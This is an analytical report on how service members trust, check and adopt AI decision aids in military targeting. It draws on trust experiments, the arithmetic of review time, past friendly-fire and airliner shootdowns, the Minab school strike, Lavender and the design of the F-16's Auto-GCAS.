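Skill at the task may also explain it. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a perfect practice score switched about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 per cent for one still in testing. People with low practice scores switched at about the same rate for both. The respondents were members of the public, and most had presumably never taken a military course on AI. Someone who can identify the aircraft unaided has a good alternative to the AI's advice, and so has more reason than someone who is guessing to consider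 how good the AI is.

People with below-average general trust in AI paid little attention to a system's testing history, while those with more trust were much more willing to follow a well-tested system.

Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is usually sensible, but it didn't help in this experiment because the testing history was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

### Was it the training?

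Kahn and colleagues did not compare cadets before and after a course, or trained cadets with untrained ones, so their experiment can't show that training caused the cadets' results. They acknowledge this, but Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the results as an effect of training.

The most obvious rival explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing will do no worse on average by taking advice of unknown quality, but a cadet who is right three times in four has good reason to keep their first answer.

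The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five practice questions measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

Outside the military, skill does seem to protect people from following wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about teaching. When participants saw only the AI's label and that label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong in 66 per cent of cases and the online participants in 75.5 per cent. The tutors' advantage was not significant when the AI gave only its reasoning, so expertise may not help with every kind of display.

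The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. They may be right, but many people had used a chatbot by 2025 and seen it make mistakes, which could have made them more careful.

The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were all at one American academy and 72 per cent were men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 per cent men. The cadets also expect to use such systems in their careers, so they may have tried harder.

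Two results count against AI education as the main cause. First, after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for other differences, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong AI advice. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, it should probably also have helped people within each group, although a simple adjustment could miss a curved relationship like the one in the earlier survey. Second, the cadets also switched less often than the public when the adviser was human. That looks more like general confidence in their own judgment than something they had learned about algorithms.

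More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by a margin of 6.9 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed were ahead by 26.6 points. The cadets' scepticism fits either account, since they could have learned it in a course or already had it when they arrived.

Even if West Point's training works, other troops may not get similar training. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues suggest testing non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers. Giving an AI course to randomly chosen units and testing everyone before and after would be even more informative.

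What the course taught would also matter. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. They recommend changes to system design and working procedures as well as training.

People may need to learn about their own abilities as much as about AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. In another study, people relied on AI more sensibly when their confidence matched their real ability. This suggests that soldiers should practise the real task with the tool they will use, then find out how often they and the tool were right, which they wouldn't learn from a lecture on machine learning.

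### Random advice about whether to kill

People were much easier to sway in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants played the operator of an armed drone and saw eight aerial pictures in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried.

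After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, Holbrook and colleagues had first shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike causes.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults online |
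| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer, so the large falls in accuracy apply only to the half of the rounds in which it disagreed. Across all rounds, accuracy would have dropped from about 72 to 63 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 53 per cent in the second.

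The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes, but they still rated it as more capable than themselves. They were more likely to change their minds when they felt unsure and when their first answer was wrong, so they had not stopped thinking altogether. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the second experiment, participants changed their answers 67.9 per cent of the time with a talkative humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

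These rates are far higher than the 23 per cent in the aircraft survey, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the aircraft survey, random advice would contradict the first answer about half the time. If people rarely switched when the adviser agreed, the public switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements and the cadets in about 28 per cent. On that assumption, the public behaved fairly similarly in the two experiments.

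The cadets still stand out, but the drone task doesn't show how they or other service members would behave in real operations. Participants could not look at the symbol again, so they had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's advice. They never learned whether they had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the advice was random. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests with military personnel.

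### What happened with military participants

Later experiments with military participants used different tasks, so they don't replicate the drone study, but they suggest that service members can be easy to influence when they have no facts to check. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then used a five-point scale to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war.

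The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About 48 per cent of the cadets changed their choice, and it made no real difference whether the adviser was a robot or a human. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice the first time changed it again. No option was correct, so these cadets were not necessarily making a mistake, but their readiness to change in both directions suggests that many had no settled view.

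People who can see the answer for themselves may pay little attention to AI. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes simulated battlefield scenarios run in Australia in 2024. Participants decided whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled people and objects on the screen. In simple scenes, where participants were confident of what they saw, the labels had no significant effect on their choices. Harder scenes, where labels might matter more, have not yet been tested.

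*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest military study and describes two experiments with a replica of a real targeting tool. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that the 2,015 Israeli military personnel showed strong algorithm aversion (reluctance to follow the tool's advice), especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led them to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

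But someone who hesitates over a strike that could kill many civilians may want stronger evidence rather than be underrating the software. Holbrook and colleagues saw similar caution in their participants, who were less willing to change their minds after judging people to be civilians than after judging them to be enemies.

Lower aversion to AI advice isn't always an improvement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that was right in 75 per cent of cases. As the researchers gave people more detail and explanations, the share of cases in which they rightly followed or rightly overrode the AI rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. But the share rose only because people became more willing to follow the AI. They were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75 per cent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026)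 argues that accepting everything is mere compliance and doesn't count as appropriate reliance.

Well-judged use doesn't guarantee better results either. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that points out possible undersea threats. Participants' use of it was reasonably well calibrated, and fatigue did not change this. Yet at times of day when they were alert, they detected and classified targets no better with the software. Fatigue also made them more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying because military operators often go short of sleep.

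## When does human approval work as a check?

Human approval works as a check when the person giving it can find out that a recommendation is wrong and stop it. Approval may still raise trust when the person can do neither. The senior American officers in Lushenko's experiment preferred systems that people partly control, but they were rating written descriptions and couldn't tell whether the person in control would have caught errors.

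A log showing that an officer approved all of a month's targets doesn't reveal whether the officer examined any of them.

### What a reviewer needs

Take an analyst who must decide whether a vehicle really is a missile launcher, as the software has labelled it. To catch a wrong label, the analyst needs:

- time to study the image as well as the label
- information from somewhere else, such as a newer image or a patrol's report
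- enough skill to tell a launcher from a bus
- authority to reject the label or hold up the strike
- no penalty for doing so, even if the vehicle turns out to be a launcher after all

When a reviewer lacks time, information or influence over the decision, having more of the other two rarely makes up for it. An expert with an extra hour but no second image can only keep studying the same blurred one. A military lawyer with good grounds for doubt achieves little if the commander has already decided and treats the advice as a formality.

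Penalties for rejecting the AI's advice are easy to overlook because they can be unwritten. If an analyst rejects a real launcher and it fires that night, everyone knows who made the decision, but the blame for approving a bus as a target also falls on the software, its vendor, whoever supplied the image and the officer who ordered the strike. An analyst who notices this may start approving doubtful cases without being ordered to. Commanders can weaken the incentive by defending refusals that were reasonable at the time, even if they proved wrong. The West Point cadets, who followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time, faced no penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

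### How review time shrinks

The average time per target is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of recommendations. Twenty reviewers each working ten hours a day have 12,000 minutes between them.

| Recommendations a day | Time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target, 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 200 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
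| 3,000 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

The right-hand column also applies if the unit keeps all 20 reviewers but has two of them look at each target.

The number of missed errors can grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose that one recommendation in 100 is wrong, and that reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors when they have four hours for each target but only 10 per cent when they have 12 minutes. With 50 recommendations a day, they miss about one error every five days. With 1,000 a day, 20 times as many, they miss nine errors every day, 45 times as many.

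The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, produced targets on this scale. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to reports summarised by The Decoder. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who told Bloomberg that Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

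US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, the 20 imaginary reviewers would have about 35 minutes for each target. The real figure could be much higher or lower, depending on how many people reviewed targets and when. Some of the reviewing also happened before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a list of fixed targets that the US has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Early review reduces the time pressure once fighting starts, but it leaves more time for conditions at the target to change.

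### Using faster tools to free time for review

The military case for these tools is that they sort data, which leaves people more time to judge the results. Retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than humans. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, made a similar argument in a video statement quoted by Newswav, and added that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Some of the work being automated, such as copying coordinates from one screen to another, doesn't make strikes safer. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that the work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand, KTVZ reports.

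Whether reviewers get the time the software saves depends on how many more targets the commander wants. Suppose the same 20 people now prepare targets as well as review them. Without AI, each target takes three hours to prepare, which leaves an hour to review each one if the unit handles 50 a day. An AI tool cuts preparation to 15 minutes.

| What the unit does | Hours spent preparing | Hours left for review | Review time per target |
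|---|---|---|---|
| 50 targets a day, no tool | 150 | 50 | 1 hour |
| 50 targets a day with the tool | 12.5 | 187.5 | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| 160 targets a day with the tool | 40 | 160 | 1 hour |
| 500 targets a day with the tool | 125 | 75 | 9 minutes |

The unit can more than triple its output without reducing the review of any target, which is a benefit. But if it multiplies its output by ten, reviewers have nine minutes per target. Commanders in a war have strong reasons to want more targets, and reviewers usually don't decide how many there are.

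David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) and AI that controls it. The software in the last row of the table only supports the kill chain, but the people in control have nine minutes per target and will have trouble disagreeing with it. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's AI project Maven, told Albergotti there is a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

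### Two accidents with opposite lessons

On 23 March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had less contact with units that might have identified the aircraft. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, was apparently not working.

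The crew had the authority to hold fire but little else that a reviewer needs. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Ten days later another Patriot killed the pilot of a Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made some sense against a heavy missile attack, but most of the aircraft over Iraq were friendly. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights within reach of some 60 Patriot units, and the board estimated that the units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If a system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, three million observations will still produce about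 three mistakes for the operator to stop.

Human control seems to have made the outcome worse on the USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the ship's crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say the crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this. The ship's Aegis system tracked the aircraft accurately. Its data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a type of transponder signal that both civilian and military aircraft use. But Aegis did not identify it as an airliner. The crew had to work out what it was and labelled it an assumed enemy, partly because it had taken off from an airport that the Iranian military also used.

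The crew then got some of the data wrong. One operator reported a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The ship's recordings contained no such code from Flight 655, and investigators thought the operator's equipment might have picked up a different aircraft at the airport. Other crew members said the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the large displays in front of him didn't show altitude. The investigators concluded that he might not have fired if he had used only the information from the ship's system.

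The Vincennes is therefore a weaker example of algorithm aversion than Kahn and colleagues suggest. The captain relied on people who had misread or misreported what the machine showed. He didn't reject a machine's advice that the aircraft was civilian, because the machine gave no such advice.

A general instruction to doubt the machine might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped Flight 655. The Patriot crew needed a source that could contradict the system. On the Vincennes, the crew reported that the aircraft was descending while the system recorded a climb, so the captain needed a quick way to notice and resolve the conflict.

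### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) puts the toll at at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, though some other counts are higher. The mission found that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and EconoTimes reports that it saw reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

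Anyone who had looked in the right place could have found the school, which was next to a Revolutionary Guard compound that the US was attacking. A Reuters investigation, republished by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* (2026), found that the school had been online for years and that a wall with bright murals separated it from the compound. Satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Albergotti.

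What went wrong inside the American military is much less certain, because nearly everything known about it comes from unnamed people. According to Futurism, sources told the New York Times in March that Central Command officers had created the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists, not AI. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years before, but that nobody acted on the note and the military's systems did not share data with each other.

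In October, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for Maven. They said military records still labelled the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. They also said some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

All these accounts trace the error to information that people had failed to update, but they conflict over AI's role. Albergotti reports that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and that the compound was probably on the old list of fixed targets. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven also recommended the site. In that case the error was not really human or AI alone, because the software passed on a human mistake and may have made it look more credible.

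Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school. But software finds such things only if someone has set it up to look for them, and according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site.

The most important unknown is what happened during the review. Albergotti says human reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have sent it for computer analysis that compares old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did, how long the reviewers spent on the site, how recent their images were, or whether anyone had doubts and kept quiet. Without those facts, nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether the reviewers lacked time, information or the freedom to object.

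Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes a programme to map where civilians were and analyse the risks before an attack, which the Pentagon began in 2022 and the Trump administration ended in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year, though they couldn't know whether it would have saved this school. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The military was cutting these specialist reviewers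 at the same time as it was using tools that produced targets faster.

The Pentagon has been slow to explain any of this. It opened a formal investigation into the Iran school strike in March, after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. More than 120 days after the attack, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had published no findings and announced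 no release date.

### Checking a target against the same records

A reviewer cannot independently check a target by consulting the database that produced it. If the database lists a school as a military building, the target file will repeat the error, and the reviewer will find that the two match. The same would happen with a paper list.

Suppose one site in 100 on a target list is wrong, and each reviewer misses one error in ten. If two reviewers use separate information and their mistakes are unrelated, only one site in 10,000 will be both wrong and approved. If both check the sites against the same faulty records, they will approve every wrong site, and adding eight more reviewers who use those records won't change that.

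Such a review can still catch a typing error in the coordinates or a forgotten legal restriction, but it can't catch a mistake in the records themselves.

AI can make the problem harder to notice. A reviewer might see the site on a ranked list, on a map and in a written summary, and count these as three sources that agree, even though the software produced all three from one old entry. Showing when somebody last verified the entry would help, but the reviewer also needs something to compare it with, such as a current image, a web search or a specialist with a separate map of where civilians are.

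A proposed American law comes close to requiring this. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it passed. But at Minab, the out-of-date military records were a non-AI source and would have confirmed the target. Requiring a separate, recent source would be more useful. The bill also exempts missile defence systems, presumably including Patriot. The exemption may be justified, since a crew under missile attack can't wait for a second source, but it leaves out the kind of system whose operators approved the 2003 shootdowns.

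### The dispute over Lavender

The Israeli army used a system called Lavender to help identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war the army largely treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and called the human role a "stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

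The army rejected this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that the person meets the relevant legal definitions and the army's own restrictions.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the army was describing what its rules require and the officers were describing what they did. Records of how long each file stayed open would do much to settle the question. Without them, outsiders have to weigh the word of several anonymous insiders against that of an army with an obvious interest in denying the charge. The officers' account is more credible because it is detailed and against their own interest, but six people can't show how every unit worked.

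If 20 seconds per review were typical, one person working ten hours a day could review all 37,000 names in about three weeks. But the length of the review may matter less than what the reviewer was looking for. Checking that a target is a man would catch cases in which the system had marked a woman by mistake. Even an hour spent on that check would not reveal that a man was a civilian with a militant's name or old phone.

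### What approval rules leave out

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that involve AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses' concern extended beyond weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. As AI does more to identify and recommend targets, people have less time to intervene.

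This was probably the hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body. The five witnesses listed came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research organisations and a university ethics centre. None represented the armed forces or a company that makes targeting software, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how targeting cells work. Their fear is still consistent with the arithmetic, and Shanahan shares it. Just Security adds that people who rely on AI may gradually lose the skill to judge without it, which would weaken review even when they have plenty of time.

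Official rules barely address when human approval works as a check. A memorandum by President Trump calls for "rigorous oversight" of military AI but does not specify who would conduct it or what it would involve, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Lushenko told the journal that defining "human oversight" is a challenge. A unit could comply with a rule that a human must approve each strike even if it gave one tired captain 1,000 targets a day to review.

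The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has published an argument that insisting on human control is no longer enough to secure trust. That seems right if human control means only that someone has signed the approval. The public and the soldiers who depend on these tools have good reason to ask how often reviewers catch mistakes.

Armed forces could test whether human approval catches mistakes by planting known errors in a targeting cell's lists during exercises, much as some airports test security staff by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. A commander would have good grounds for relying on the approval of reviewers who caught 45 of 50 planted errors, whereas catching only five would show that the approval step was mostly a formality. Some of the errors should be planted in the database, to test whether reviewers look beyond it. The organisers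 would also need to run the test at wartime speed, because reviewers who do well with 50 targets a day may do badly with 1,000.

Judging how well people check AI in real operations requires records of what the AI recommended, what the reviewer looked at and how long the decision took, but those records may not exist. When the US military was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. Without knowing that, it can't assess how well anyone checked the AI's work.

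## How does fit with existing work affect trust and use?

Service members use a tool more when it fits the way their unit already works, and regular use of a reliable tool gives them good reason to trust it. Good fit can also let people approve a bad recommendation with little effort. The best-documented case is a system that keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground, which pilots came to accept largely because it didn't interfere with their flying. But it also performed extremely well, and researchers haven't separated the effects of fit and performance.

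### Why people abandon an accurate tool

Suppose a brigade gives its intelligence analysts a program that finds vehicles in drone images. It runs on a separate laptop that doesn't connect to the systems the analysts already use for maps, messages and reports, so an analyst who finds a launcher has to retype its coordinates into the reporting system.

Searching an image by eye takes ten minutes. With the program, an analyst spends two minutes loading the image, two checking the result and three retyping it, or seven in all. But if half the images produce a false alarm that takes six minutes to rule out, the average rises to ten minutes and the program saves no time. An analyst who goes back to searching by eye may still think the program finds vehicles well. In Lee and See's terms, this analyst trusts the program, but circumstances keep that trust from becoming reliance.

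Poor fit can also damage trust. If results take 20 minutes to arrive and a detected truck has driven off by then, a correct detection looks like a mistake. If an analyst mistypes a coordinate, the artillery battery that receives it may blame the program. False alarms are probably worse than either, because they waste time and are real evidence that the program makes errors.

Unclear responsibility has less predictable effects. If nobody has decided who is responsible when the program misses a launcher, some analysts will search every image again by eye, which doubles the work, and others will assume that somebody else has checked.

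The network also matters, because a program that depends on a distant server can work well in barracks and stop in the field when jamming cuts the link. It is more dangerous if the screen keeps showing the last positions it received, since an old map looks just like a current one. The version of Maven at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research centre CSIS. With so many sources, users can't easily tell when one has stopped sending data.

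*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, on autonomous weapons. The soldiers worried about malfunctions, weather, battery life, network connections and how a weapon would handle unexpected situations. They judged the whole weapon, not just its AI, so weight, ruggedness and ease of use mattered to them much as they would for a new rifle or truck.

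Some also expected to have to stay close to an AI weapon and watch it more carefully than usual to make sure it worked. This is a serious problem of fit, because a platoon saves no labour by using an armed robot if one of its soldiers has to follow the robot around.

The soldiers wanted an AI weapon to do three things they wouldn't ask of an ordinary weapon: tell targets from non-targets, show its status and how it reached its conclusions, and let people control it throughout an attack, especially with an emergency stop. To learn about a system, decision-makers most wanted to use it themselves in varied and difficult conditions. If they couldn't, they wanted to hear from soldiers who had. They also wanted test results from people with no stake in the outcome.

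They were less consistent about accuracy. In written answers, some wanted a system to tell friend from foe at least 90 per cent of the time, and some wanted 100 per cent. But in two other questionnaires, about how confident an AI would have to be before a soldier acted on its output, the average answers were only about 70 to 80 per cent. If the AI's confidence is accurate, one in five identifications made at 80 per cent confidence is wrong. The answers may not conflict, because the questions covered several stages of an attack, and a soldier might need less evidence to look more closely at something than to shoot it. Only 22 people answered one of these questionnaires and 10 answered the other, so the averages are very tentative.

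Most of the survey was about weapons the soldiers had only imagined. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the results preliminary and recommend asking about particular systems after soldiers have used them or at least seen a demonstration.

### A system that stays out of the pilot's way

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control when a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

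Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the three rules behind its design, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collision.

Auto-GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, puts avoiding collisions last among its priorities because pilots can switch it off, and it saves nobody when it is off. Suppose 100 flights would otherwise crash into the ground. A system that never annoys pilots and prevents 98 of the crashes does better than one that could prevent all 100 but prevents only 90 because it pulls up so early that one pilot in ten turns it off.

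The engineers therefore had to find out when pilots would regard a rescue as interference. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that, as a result, the system acts when the pilot has 1.5 seconds left to avoid hitting the ground.

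Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. Time works better because height alone is a poor measure of danger. At 500 feet, a jet may be safe in level flight but unable to pull out of a steep dive.

Lyons and colleagues then interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with the system and found that they trusted it mainly because of its record of avoiding false alarms. The pilots said it didn't step in sooner than they would have. They also trusted it because it was reliable, because two arrows on their display moved together as the pull-up approached, and because it used the pull-up they had learned in training.

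Eleven of the pilots drew their trust on a graph against the system's capability, once for when they first met it and once for the end. Most started by trusting it too little and finished just below the line where trust matches capability. Koltai and colleagues read this as calibration with some healthy scepticism left over. But the pilots supplied both the trust and the capability ratings, so the graph shows only that their trust came to match their own opinion of the system, which could have been wrong.

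Separate evidence supports that opinion. Air Combat Command, the Air Force command that runs the fighter fleet, reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. By the rule that gave 1 per cent for 300 clean trials, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one pull-up in 550 would fail in similar conditions. Since 2014 the Air Force Research Laboratory has credited the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

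The interviews also found obstacles unrelated to how well the system worked or fitted into a flight. Some people in the Air Force believed that crashes into the ground weed out weak pilots. Several pilots thought Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but didn't mention needing it themselves. There was gossip that the system had failed, although none of the crashed aircraft had carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had flown with something else. Pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did.

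Too much trust was also a risk. Three of the 15 said that having the system would change how pilots fly, and one said he had felt comfortable flying lower with it. The arrows warn a pilot of a pull-up, but they could make this risk worse, since he might also use them to judge how close to the ground he could go. There was therefore a case for having them either on or off by default. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted them off, while those who tested it for operational use mostly wanted them on.

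All of these pilots had worked on the system or tested it, so they probably judged it more favorably. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) later interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. After the first year, the researchers judged that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. The lives it had saved contributed to that trust, and pilots tended to attribute its faults to hardware. But the researchers again found that the arrows might change how pilots flew.

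### What carries over to AI

Pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS is weak evidence about whether anyone should trust a target-recognition model. Auto-GCAS is conventional automation, not machine learning, and it has one narrow task. It also doesn't face an enemy who can disguise or move targets after learning how the software works. A pilot finds out within seconds whether a pull-up was necessary, whereas an analyst may never find out whether a vehicle was a launcher.

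The design method carries over better. The engineers measured what users would count as interference before setting the threshold, and they chose a manoeuvre that pilots already knew. Developers of an AI planning tool could similarly observe when staff officers want a suggestion and when they would rather be left alone, and could have the tool write its plans in the format the staff already uses.

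The case also suggests that service members will accept a lot of automation if its limits are clear. On a ten-level scale, 64 per cent of the test pilots chose level 7 as the highest they would be comfortable with. At that level, the computer does the whole job and then reports what it did to the human. Senior officers in Lushenko's experiment trusted fully autonomous systems least, but they were rating systems they had never seen. Letting a machine fly for a few seconds to save the pilot's life is also a much smaller concession than letting it fire a weapon.

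The pilots with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS accepted the least automation. Experience may have made the others more accepting, or the pilots who liked the system may have stayed with the programme longer.

The rule against interference needs the most caution. It suits a rescue system, because a pilot who is awake and in control seldom needs rescuing. But in targeting, interruption can be useful. Software that makes an officer stop and open a recent image before approving a strike may be the only thing that prevents a strike on the wrong target, even though it is a nuisance whenever the target is correct.

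### How an Army corps adapted Maven

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps fitted Maven to its work by using it in repeated exercises. A general from the corps said at a conference that the series, called Scarlet Dragon, began in 2020 as a way to find possible targets with AI and pass them digitally to the units that would fire (MeriTalk, 2024). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes what followed, based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and a visit to one of the exercises.

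Developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing, feedback and release, timed to match the corps' exercises. Each exercise started with simple simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets. Soldiers soon saw whether a new feature helped, and officers could change the unit's procedures while the developers changed the software. General Michael Kurilla, who then led the corps, measured progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets, not by whether the developers met a software schedule. At least 21 companies took part, and the contractor in charge dropped some and brought in others.

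Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed. It still worked, but they went to the developers, who improved it for a wider range of weather. This illustrates how fit and calibrated trust can support each other. The soldiers used the tool often enough to notice the weakness, and they had someone to report it to. A unit with no developer nearby could only put up with the same weakness or stop using the tool.

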